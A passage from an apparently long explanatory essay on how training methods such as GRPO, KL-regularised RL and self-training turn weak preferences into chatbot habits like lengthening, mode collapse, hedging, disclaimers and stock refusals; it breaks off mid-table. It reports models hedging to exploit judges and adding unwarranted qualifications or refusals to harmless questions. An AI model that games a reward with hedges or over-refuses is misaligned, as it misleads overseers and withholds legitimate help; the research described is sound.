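Here $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. GRPO then averages over the response's $|o_i|$ tokens, so each token has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training penalizes each token of the long wrong answer less, so wrong answers tend to become longer. For right answers the effect reverses, because short ones get more credit per token. Several open-source versions of PPO also divide by length, although PPO's own formula doesn't.

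Some evidence beyond the formula supports this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that models fine-tuned with a related method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained only on right ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that the bias lengthens responses on hard training sets, where the model gets more answers wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the effect is small, but larger in a related algorithm, GSPO. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, which supports the second view, but equal positive and negative totals needn't have equal effects on length. Variants such as DAPO, which gives every token in the batch the same weight, only partly reduce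 the bias, according to *λ-GRPO* (2025).

### How much of the length is useful?

A developer could reply to all this that longer outputs are sometimes better. Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. The evidence is clearest for mathematics, where Li, Lou and colleagues compared their method with fixed limits on length during training. AIME24 is a set of difficult competition problems, and MATH500 is easier:

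| Training | AIME24 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Rescaled reward | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

On MATH500, the stricter limit removed three quarters of the tokens and lowered the score by less than a point. On AIME24 it lowered the score by 8.5 points, so some of the long reasoning there helped. The rescaled reward allows for this difference because it compares each response with others to the same problem, and it did best on both sets with far fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO.

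Ordinary GRPO doesn't reliably add length where it helps. When Li, Lou and colleagues trained a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, with it, the model's reasoning on AIME24 fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, while its score rose from 52.4 to 57.1. On MATH500, its reasoning grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, but its score stayed at 92.1.

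## How does a slight preference become a fixed habit?

The preferences behind these patterns are often weak, as with the preference for longer answers in WebGPT, but training can turn them into strong habits even under a KL penalty. The stronger the preference is relative to the penalty, the stronger the habit can become.

### How much does the KL penalty hold back?

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

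$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance.

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The net gain from extra probability must therefore be the same for every answer. Taking the derivative, as Juneja, Nathani and Wang do in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), turns this condition into

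$$r(x,y) = \lambda + \beta\,\big(1 + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). DPO's implicit reward is the same equation rearranged, so DPO has the same optimum.

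Suppose the reference model uses some stock phrase in 1% of its answers, and answers with the phrase score 0.2 higher but are otherwise no different. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the factor is $\exp(0.2/0.05) = \exp(4)$, or about 54.6. The new share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 54.6}{0.01 \times 54.6 + 0.99} \approx 36\%$$

A score advantage of 0.2 means a judge picks the answer with the phrase 55% of the time. A comparison records only which answer is better, not how often the phrase should appear, so a judge who slightly likes the phrase in each comparison cannot object to seeing it in every third answer.

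The result depends heavily on $\beta$, because halving it squares the factor:

| β | Factor | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 36% |
| 0.025 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are the shares at the optimum, and a real training run may stop well before it gets there.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

In the example, the judge liked one particular phrase. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general preference, typicality bias. They cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust text that is easy to process. Raters might then favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are just as good.

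They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

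Suppose a model can open a story in three equally good ways, with reference probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the power is 5. Raising the three probabilities to the fifth power and rescaling them gives about 92, 7 and 1%. Sampling among the original three openings at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect, but training has changed the model itself, so the effect remains when the user samples at temperature 1.

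To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in familiarity to one above it raised an answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

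Among equally correct answers, a clearer or better organised one is still more helpful and may also be more probable under a base model, so part of the estimate could reflect real quality. In a second test, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 51.6 to 61.7% of pairs from four preference datasets. That test didn't control for quality at all, and GPT-4 rather than people had judged the pairs in one of the datasets.

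The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula with a $\beta$ of 0.05 gives a power of 12.4. But if raters respond to the average, the value for a 200-token answer is 0.57/200, and the power is only about 1.06, equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.95. The study is decent evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish that the bias is strong enough to cause collapse.

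Typicality bias also explains some habits better than others. It makes the reference model's most probable answers even more probable, so it could explain why a chat model tells the same joke about coffee five times in a row. The name "Elara" is harder to explain this way because it hardly occurs in OLMo 3's pretraining data. The bias could make the name more common only after supervised fine-tuning had made it probable in the reference model's output.

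### Is collapse built into the objective?

If small advantages grow this much, the training objective itself might be the problem. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it is. (Mode collapse means that nearly all the probability ends up on one or a few answers.) They compare the optimal probabilities of two answers, which removes $Z$:

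$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With a $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by about 22,000. When two answers have the same reward, as often happens in RLVR, the ratio stays as it was in the reference model, however small $\beta$ is, so an unusual but correct solution remains just as rare relative to the usual one. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that even perfect optimisation of this objective will produce collapse. The case of equal rewards is a weaker argument for this, since keeping the reference model's proportions preserves whatever variety the correct answers had.

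Juneja and colleagues conclude from the same formula that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which looks like the opposite result. An exponential is never zero, so every answer the reference model could give remains possible at the optimum.

Both results are mathematically correct, but they define "collapse" differently. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one scores 0.02 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.001. The worse answer ends up with a probability of about one in 500 million, so it is still possible, but no user is likely to see it. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition is therefore more useful to someone reading a model's answers. Juneja and colleagues also note that probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weakens.

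A real model may not be able to reach the optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. But many models can't represent that distribution, and repeating a few safe answers may be an easier way for them to score well.

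He demonstrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last digits match. The toy model picks each digit based only on the one before it, so it can't directly match the last digit to the first, but it can still do well by repeating a digit. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of its output, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1, 000 alone made up 97%. The other six correct sequences would have made up about 49% of the ideal output. A more flexible toy model, which could represent the ideal, also collapsed when $\beta$ was small, because of the path of training. Dymetman calls the general argument a qualitative prediction and not a guarantee.

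Some recent RLVR methods drop the KL penalty, which removes the pull back towards the reference model. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then in a simplified model

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

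Suppose two correct answers have shares of 40% and 20%, and a wrong answer has the other 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.16 − 0.08, which is positive, so the more common correct answer pulls further ahead even though both are equally good. If all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the shares don't change. Sinha and colleagues claim that the effect occurs even then, which contradicts their own equation. The effect requires some worse answers to displace, and it slows down as they disappear.

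The mathematics therefore shows that collapse is easy to produce, but not every training run produces it. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, for example, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

### Can a model choose at random?

Collapse should be easiest to see when a user asks for a random choice, since the model's answers should then vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o several options with stated probabilities and asked it to pick one, 200 times for each of seven sets of probabilities, at temperature 1. One option per set accounted for over 94% of calls. When told to pick A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o picked A every time, and when the percentages were swapped, it switched to B. When 1 and 5 were equally likely and nothing in between was allowed, it always picked 1, so it followed the instruction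 about which options were allowed but not the one about how often to pick them.

The concentration varied more when GPT-4o could pick freely:

| Request | Favourite | Share of calls | Share if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 50% |
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 1% |
| Letter | G | 47% | 4% |

When 42 was ruled out, 37 became the new favourite, chosen in 52% of calls. Five other model families also had favourite numbers between 1 and 100, though mostly different ones.

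Raising the temperature can't realistically fix this. For some of the stated probabilities, the top option led the second by more than 14 units of log-probability, which is odds of over a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of about 17, and the API allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues also compared how well base models and their instruction-tuned versions sampled from five sets of stated probabilities. They measured the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. After instruction tuning, the average rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were not reliable either, and the tuned Llama did better than its base version on the 70/30 choice. Further pretraining on code did not make Qwen's sampling worse, so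 extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

For OLMo-2, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO increased it by about the same amount. The public description of Mistral-7B mentions SFT but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reward maximisation can't be the only cause. However, SFT doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can move a model towards the right amount of variety whether it starts with too little or too much, depending on the model and the data.

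The tuned models still have the relevant knowledge. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities in one answer, the distance was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it picked one option per call. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this ability as a remedy.

The failure matters for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. When GPT-4o played the same person and answered the same opinion question 50 times, it gave an identical answer every time in 57% of cases. This isn't necessarily an error, since a real person might be just as consistent. The clearer problem is that the combined answers of 100 such personas still differed from the real survey results by 0.46.

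### How did the goblins spread through ChatGPT?

The formulas treat each prompt separately, but a habit can spread from one kind of prompt to another. OpenAI describes in unusual detail how this happened with goblins.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked OpenAI to include both words in the search. Both had become more common, but the increase didn't seem alarming. It was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of the goblins to the Nerdy personality. The system prompt for that personality instructed the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

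OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This figure measures how consistently the reward favoured these words. It doesn't measure the size of the advantage, which could have been small, as the phrase example shows.

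According to the formula, answers to prompts without the Nerdy reward should not change. But the same model weights produce the answers to every prompt, which would explain why the goblins also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. Some outputs from reinforcement learning became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to produce more of the same. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and an excess that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

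The phrase example illustrates how quickly such a loop can work. If the model that uses the phrase in 36% of its answers becomes the reference model for a second round, with the same reward and $\beta$, the penalty keeps the new model close to a reference that already has the habit. The optimal share rises to 97%, the same as if $\beta$ had been half as large from the start.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, which would explain why it still had the habit. OpenAI hasn't published the reward or the number of affected examples, so outsiders can't check its account or tell how much the reuse of outputs contributed.

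### What happens when a model trains on its own output?

Some habits can grow in such a loop without any reward. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, took five small, older models, including GPT-2, and repeatedly trained each one on its own writing. In every round, the model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them once. No human text was mixed in. After ten rounds, GPT-2's use of several features had changed as follows:

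| Feature | Change |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Em dashes | +29% |
| Passives | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

Connectives, hedges and em dashes are all features that people associate with chat assistants, yet no judge had rewarded them here.

Sampling settings can produce some of this drift. Liu sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If every round copied the previous one perfectly, the combined power after ten rounds would be about 2.9, and an option that started at 50% against rivals at 30% and 20% would reach about 77%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu reports the same overall pattern with other sampling methods.

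Liu's own explanation is that features requiring more nested grammar disappear, while words and punctuation that a writer can insert almost anywhere remain. Across the five models, grammatical depth correlated moderately with how fast a feature declined (0.54). The correlation disappeared when he trained on human text instead. But for GPT-2 alone, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant, and exclamation marks, which need no grammar at all, declined the most. Liu suggests that they were too rare at the start for the loop to amplify them.

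Developers don't normally train a model on its own output alone. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), theoretical work shows that variety inevitably collapses when model output replaces all the real data in each generation, but can remain stable when model output is added to the real data. Web text is closer to the second case, since most pages still contain only human writing. Post-training data can be closer to the first, because much of it comes from models and developers often keep only the outputs that scored well. Liu's experiment didn't select outputs this way, so it can't show how much faster a habit would grow with selection.

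## How do models hedge, correct and qualify what they say?

Hedges such as "perhaps" became more common when Liu trained GPT-2 on its own output, even though nothing rewarded them. Chat assistants also learn from judges' preferences, and judges react differently to different kinds of qualification. Suppose someone asks about a red patch on their arm (the answers are made up):

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
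| Hedge | It's probably eczema. |
| Disclaimer | I'm not a doctor, so please don't treat this as a diagnosis. |
| Corrective framing | This isn't just dry skin. It's a sign that your body needs care. |

The hedge shows how far to trust the claim. The disclaimer limits responsibility for the answer but doesn't change how likely eczema is. The corrective framing makes the answer more emphatic, even though it looks like a qualification. In this example, nobody had suggested dry skin.

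### Cautious wording and real uncertainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Across prompts that asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of answers expressed certainty, as in "I'm certain it's A", and 14% expressed doubt. The certain answers were right more often than the doubtful ones (53% against 32%, where guessing would score 25%), but they were still wrong almost half the time.

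Readers also treat the absence of a hedge as confidence. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on nearly 90% of answers that began with an expression of certainty, and nearly 90% of plain answers like "The answer is". They relied on only about 10% of answers that expressed doubt. Since most of the models' answers were plain, the missing hedges probably misled people more than the overconfident phrases did.

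Later studies found similar problems. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and other work from that year in which they used hedging words inconsistently.

Adding hedges helps readers only if the hedged claims are wrong more often than the others. Suppose a model makes 200 claims, 150 true and 50 false, and adds "may" to 60 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones. The hedged claims and the plain claims are then both true 75% of the time, so readers can't use the hedges to decide which claims to check.

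A hedge can also be in the wrong place. An answer might state a false opening date for a bridge as fact and then add that "historical records may vary", which makes the answer sound careful without hedging the date itself.

### How raters and reward models treat doubt

Zhou and colleagues traced the shortage of hedges to preference training. When they asked GPT-3 models for a level of certainty, the base model and the fine-tuned model expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often. They also tested a public reward model on very short responses to questions about capital cities. Its average score was 4.03 for plain responses, 0.82 for certain ones and −1.86 for doubtful ones. By the standard formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful responses means that a judge would prefer the plain response 99.7% of the time.

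The preferences in the reward model's training data were much weaker. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the preferred answers and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, plain answers won about 9% more often than doubtful ones and about 9% more often than certain ones, so raters didn't reward confident phrases. They may have disliked doubtful answers partly because such answers are more often wrong, since the comparison didn't control for quality. As with length, the reward model seems to have turned a slight preference into a strong one.

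### Do models hedge more or less than people?

Studies disagree, probably because they set different tasks. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to talk quiz takers into a given answer. Claude used significantly fewer hedges per word than the human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding. It also used more words like "completely" and "totally", which predicted whether the quiz takers complied, while hedges did not. Claude had a good reason not to hedge because it was told to persuade, so the study doesn't show how much it hedges when answering ordinary questions.

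*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. Human facilitators used 116 hedges and Llama used 94, though the typical turn in both groups had none.

Recent GPT models do the opposite when they revise scientific papers. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked 12 models to revise each paragraph so that it would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted "ungrounded" qualifications, meaning sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the original paragraph. It also tracked what happened to each of the authors' claims. Some of the results were:

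| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words of result analysis | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added about one such qualification every 77 words. For example, it might write that a result does "not by itself establish" an explanation the authors had given.

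How often models add these qualifications depends heavily on the request. None of the 12 models added them when asked only to polish a paragraph. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra added them about 80% as often as it did under the peer-review prompt. It added them most often when the prompt asked it to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared a sample of the changes with the full papers. Both judged 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes to be retractions, and they agreed that 13 of those were warranted and one was unnecessary. The added qualifications were warranted less often. Of 60, most of them from GPT-6 Astra, both students judged 16 warranted, 3 wrong and 36 redundant, meaning that they weren't false but added nothing new for a careful reader.

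Models also hedge differently depending on who seems to be asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, sent 41 models the same mental health cases in the words of a clinician, a relative or the patient. When the models mentioned certain antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they included a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians, but in only 4 of 82 to patients and relatives. Answers to patients and relatives used phrases such as "sometimes doctors add". Measuring a model's hedging with a single figure would hide this difference.

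### Can qualifications earn a higher score?

The preference data that Zhou and colleagues studied penalised doubt, but a judge that looks for unsupported claims might reward it. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score the revised paragraphs from 1 to 10. When another model deleted only the ungrounded qualifications, the overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Scores fell more when more words were deleted, so some of the drop may reflect missing content.

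Four human readers, by contrast, rated paragraphs less readable when GPT-6 Astra had revised them to answer a reviewer's likely concerns than when it had polished them (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7). They also thought the authors seemed less certain in the revised paragraphs (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5). No reader saw both versions of the same paragraph. The group was very small, but the results suggest that text selected by AI reviewers could become more heavily qualified than readers want.

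*Style over Substance?* (2026) seems to contradict Liao and colleagues' result for AI reviewers. In its rewrites of 504 papers, adding hedges to confident versions lowered the scores given by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two studies used different reviewers and probably tested different kinds of qualification. Liao and colleagues removed statements about what the evidence doesn't show, while *Style over Substance?* measured how often hedging expressions appeared. A reviewer could reward a stated limitation and still mark down a paper for using "may" in every sentence.

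Some developers already treat hedging as a way to exploit a judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-0.1 \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedges in a caption and $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that grows with its length. Five hedges over the allowance leave about 61% of the reward. Without such a penalty, a judge that deducts points for false statements but excuses hedged ones would make it safest to hedge everything. Something similar might have happened with recent GPT models, but Liao and colleagues saw only their outputs and can't say which part of training caused the habit.

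### What happened to "I'm not a doctor"?

Medical disclaimers have become much rarer in many models. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model isn't a medical professional or isn't qualified to give medical advice. On average, 26.3% of answers from 2022 models included such a statement, compared with 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

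These averages depend on which models Sharma and colleagues included. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%, accounts for about 85% of the 2024 average, and the other eight models from that year averaged about 1.3%. Among the OpenAI models alone, which give a cleaner comparison, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

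Newer models don't all continue this decline. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, disclaimers appeared in 11% of 35,055 answers, and the rates for cases in the patient's own words were:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 12% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 31% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 56% | Grok 4.6: 40% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 27% | Kimi K3: 1% |
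| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus: 91% | Qwen 3.8 Max: 4% |

Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, which included 100 mental health questions, so xAI's models may have started using them again. But Sharma and colleagues used common search queries as prompts, while Flathers and colleagues used descriptions of people with symptoms, which may be more likely to produce a warning. The older Qwen3-8B gave disclaimers in only 8% of these answers, so Alibaba's rates also rose before they fell. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model families or generations.

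Advice to see a professional is far more common than a disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues used an automatic judge and found such advice in 85% of answers, although human coders found it in only 74% of the sample they checked. The judge's rate was 95% for patients and relatives and 66% for clinicians. Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count this advice, so their figures don't show that models stopped sending people to doctors.

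Both studies used the API, where Anthropic's instruction to mention that Claude is not a lawyer or financial adviser doesn't apply. They also covered only medicine, so legal and financial warnings may have changed differently.

### Measuring "not X but Y"

*Artificial Epanorthosis* takes its title from the term in classical rhetoric for returning to something one has just said to strengthen, soften or retract it, as in "he is good, indeed excellent". The typical chatbot version, "This is not a course. It is a journey", differs slightly because the speaker never claimed it was a course.

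The paper reports a small English pilot study with three sizes of Claude. It counted "not X but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y" in passages of a few hundred words:

| Genre | Human writers, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
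| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |

Claude used the construction about twice as often as people did in speeches, and much less often than people did in informal answers. In speeches, the smallest model used it at the human rate, and the two larger ones used it well above that rate. *Artificial Epanorthosis* calls these results suggestive, because neither would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches are also by people like Lincoln and Jefferson, whose style was more formal than most modern speakers'.

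The counting method may matter even more. In a test of an Italian version of the detector, 82% of the cases it found in model text were real corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where most were ordinary contrasts. If the English detector made errors at the same rates, the real figures for speeches would be about 27 for Claude and 2.5 for people, a ratio of 11. For informal answers, they would be about 1.1 and 1.4, and Claude's apparent shortage would nearly disappear. This calculation is rough because it ignores cases the detector missed and nobody has checked the English version.

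A larger study, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve 3,000 paragraphs from language-technology papers. The new versions contained more negations and more adverbial clauses (such as "although the sample is small"). That fits a more qualified style, but a negation can also be an ordinary statement, such as "the method does not need labels". The models that Liao and colleagues tested added no ungrounded doubts when polishing, so many of the extra negations may just rephrase the original text. Twenty experts who compared original and improved paragraphs tended to find the improved ones clearer.

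### Why would a model use corrective framing?

*Artificial Epanorthosis* proposes three causes, but its measurements don't test any of them directly. One is persuasive training text, such as advertising copy. This fits the high rate in speeches and Claude's high rate in promotional text, 26.4 per 10,000 words. But imitation alone wouldn't produce twice the human rate in speeches unless the speeches in the training data differ from those in the human sample.

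According to the paper, preference training is the most likely main cause, because raters like answers that sound confident. Zhou and colleagues' data give this explanation little support, since raters preferred plain answers to ones that expressed certainty. Raters may like corrective framing for other reasons, such as its rhythm or apparent insight. Researchers could test this by showing raters pairs of answers that differ only in that framing, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for other features.

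*Artificial Epanorthosis* treats generating one token at a time as a weaker influence. A model that can't go back and edit can easily start a contrast, because "This is not just a" can introduce almost any noun. After "This is not just a course", a second half beginning "It's" or "but" is very likely, so if training raised the probability of the opening from 1% to 3%, the whole construction would become about three times as common. If token-by-token generation were the only cause, models would overuse the construction in every genre, but Claude's rate in encyclopedia articles was close to the human one. Base models also generate text this way, so comparing a base model with its post-trained version would help to separate this influence from preference training, but the paper didn't include that comparison.

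## Where does the standard refusal come from?

Hedges and disclaimers accompany an answer, while a refusal replaces it. A typical refusal has four parts (the example is made up):

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Apology | I'm sorry, |
| Statement | but I can't help with forging a prescription. |
| Reason | Using a forged prescription is a crime, and the wrong medicine could harm you. |
| Alternative | If you've run out of medicine, a pharmacist may be able to arrange an emergency supply. |

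The apology and most of the statement could open almost any refusal, but the reason and the alternative depend on the request, and many refusals leave them out.

The word "can't" in a refusal is ambiguous. A model that says it can't write a prescription could probably write a convincing one, but its training discourages it from doing so. A text-only model might also say it can't sing when someone asks it to, and that is literally true.

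### "Cannot" and "should not"

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts 8,650 refusals from public post-training datasets into 16 categories. The "should not" categories cover requests that would break the law, expose private information, spread dangerous knowledge, produce explicit or offensive content, or go against the system prompt. The "cannot" categories cover requests that make no sense, need a skill or a medium the model lacks, or depend on missing information, such as a recent event, a fact nobody knows, or code the user forgot to include.

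The categories overlap, and about 27% of the refusals received more than one label. For example, a text-only model that declines to draw a violent picture has two kinds of reason to refuse, because it can't produce images and the requested content is violent.

It is often hard to tell which kind a refusal is. When four people labelled the same 501 refusals, they all agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Von Recum and colleagues had picked varied and unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary refusals would probably be higher. But many refusals included no reason, so the labellers had to guess it from the request.

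More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of logged chatbot conversations, and another 884 came from ShareGPT, where people share their ChatGPT conversations. A model trained on these datasets therefore learns to refuse partly from earlier chatbots, much as OLMo 3 probably learned the name "Elara" from other models' stories. However, these examples can't show how uniform refusals are, because the researchers found most of them by searching for texts similar to refusals they already had.

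### How a few sentences teach the decision

In SFT, the model has to predict the first token of each answer from the prompt alone. If every refusal in the data begins with "I'm sorry", predicting that opening means deciding whether to refuse. The model may learn to do this from a single alarming word. If "kill" occurs only in prompts that receive refusals, the model can predict the opening correctly for those prompts without learning the difference between killing a person and killing a computer process. Preference training probably strengthens the tendency to open with "I'm sorry". When a judge prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, the two usually differ from the first token, so training can favour the refusal simply by making that opening more likely.

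Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how much the form of the refusals matters. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, keeping the requests the same and changing only how the example answers declined them. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" The results for Llama 3.1 8B on two of the test sets were:

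| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless questions answered (XSTest-Safe) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
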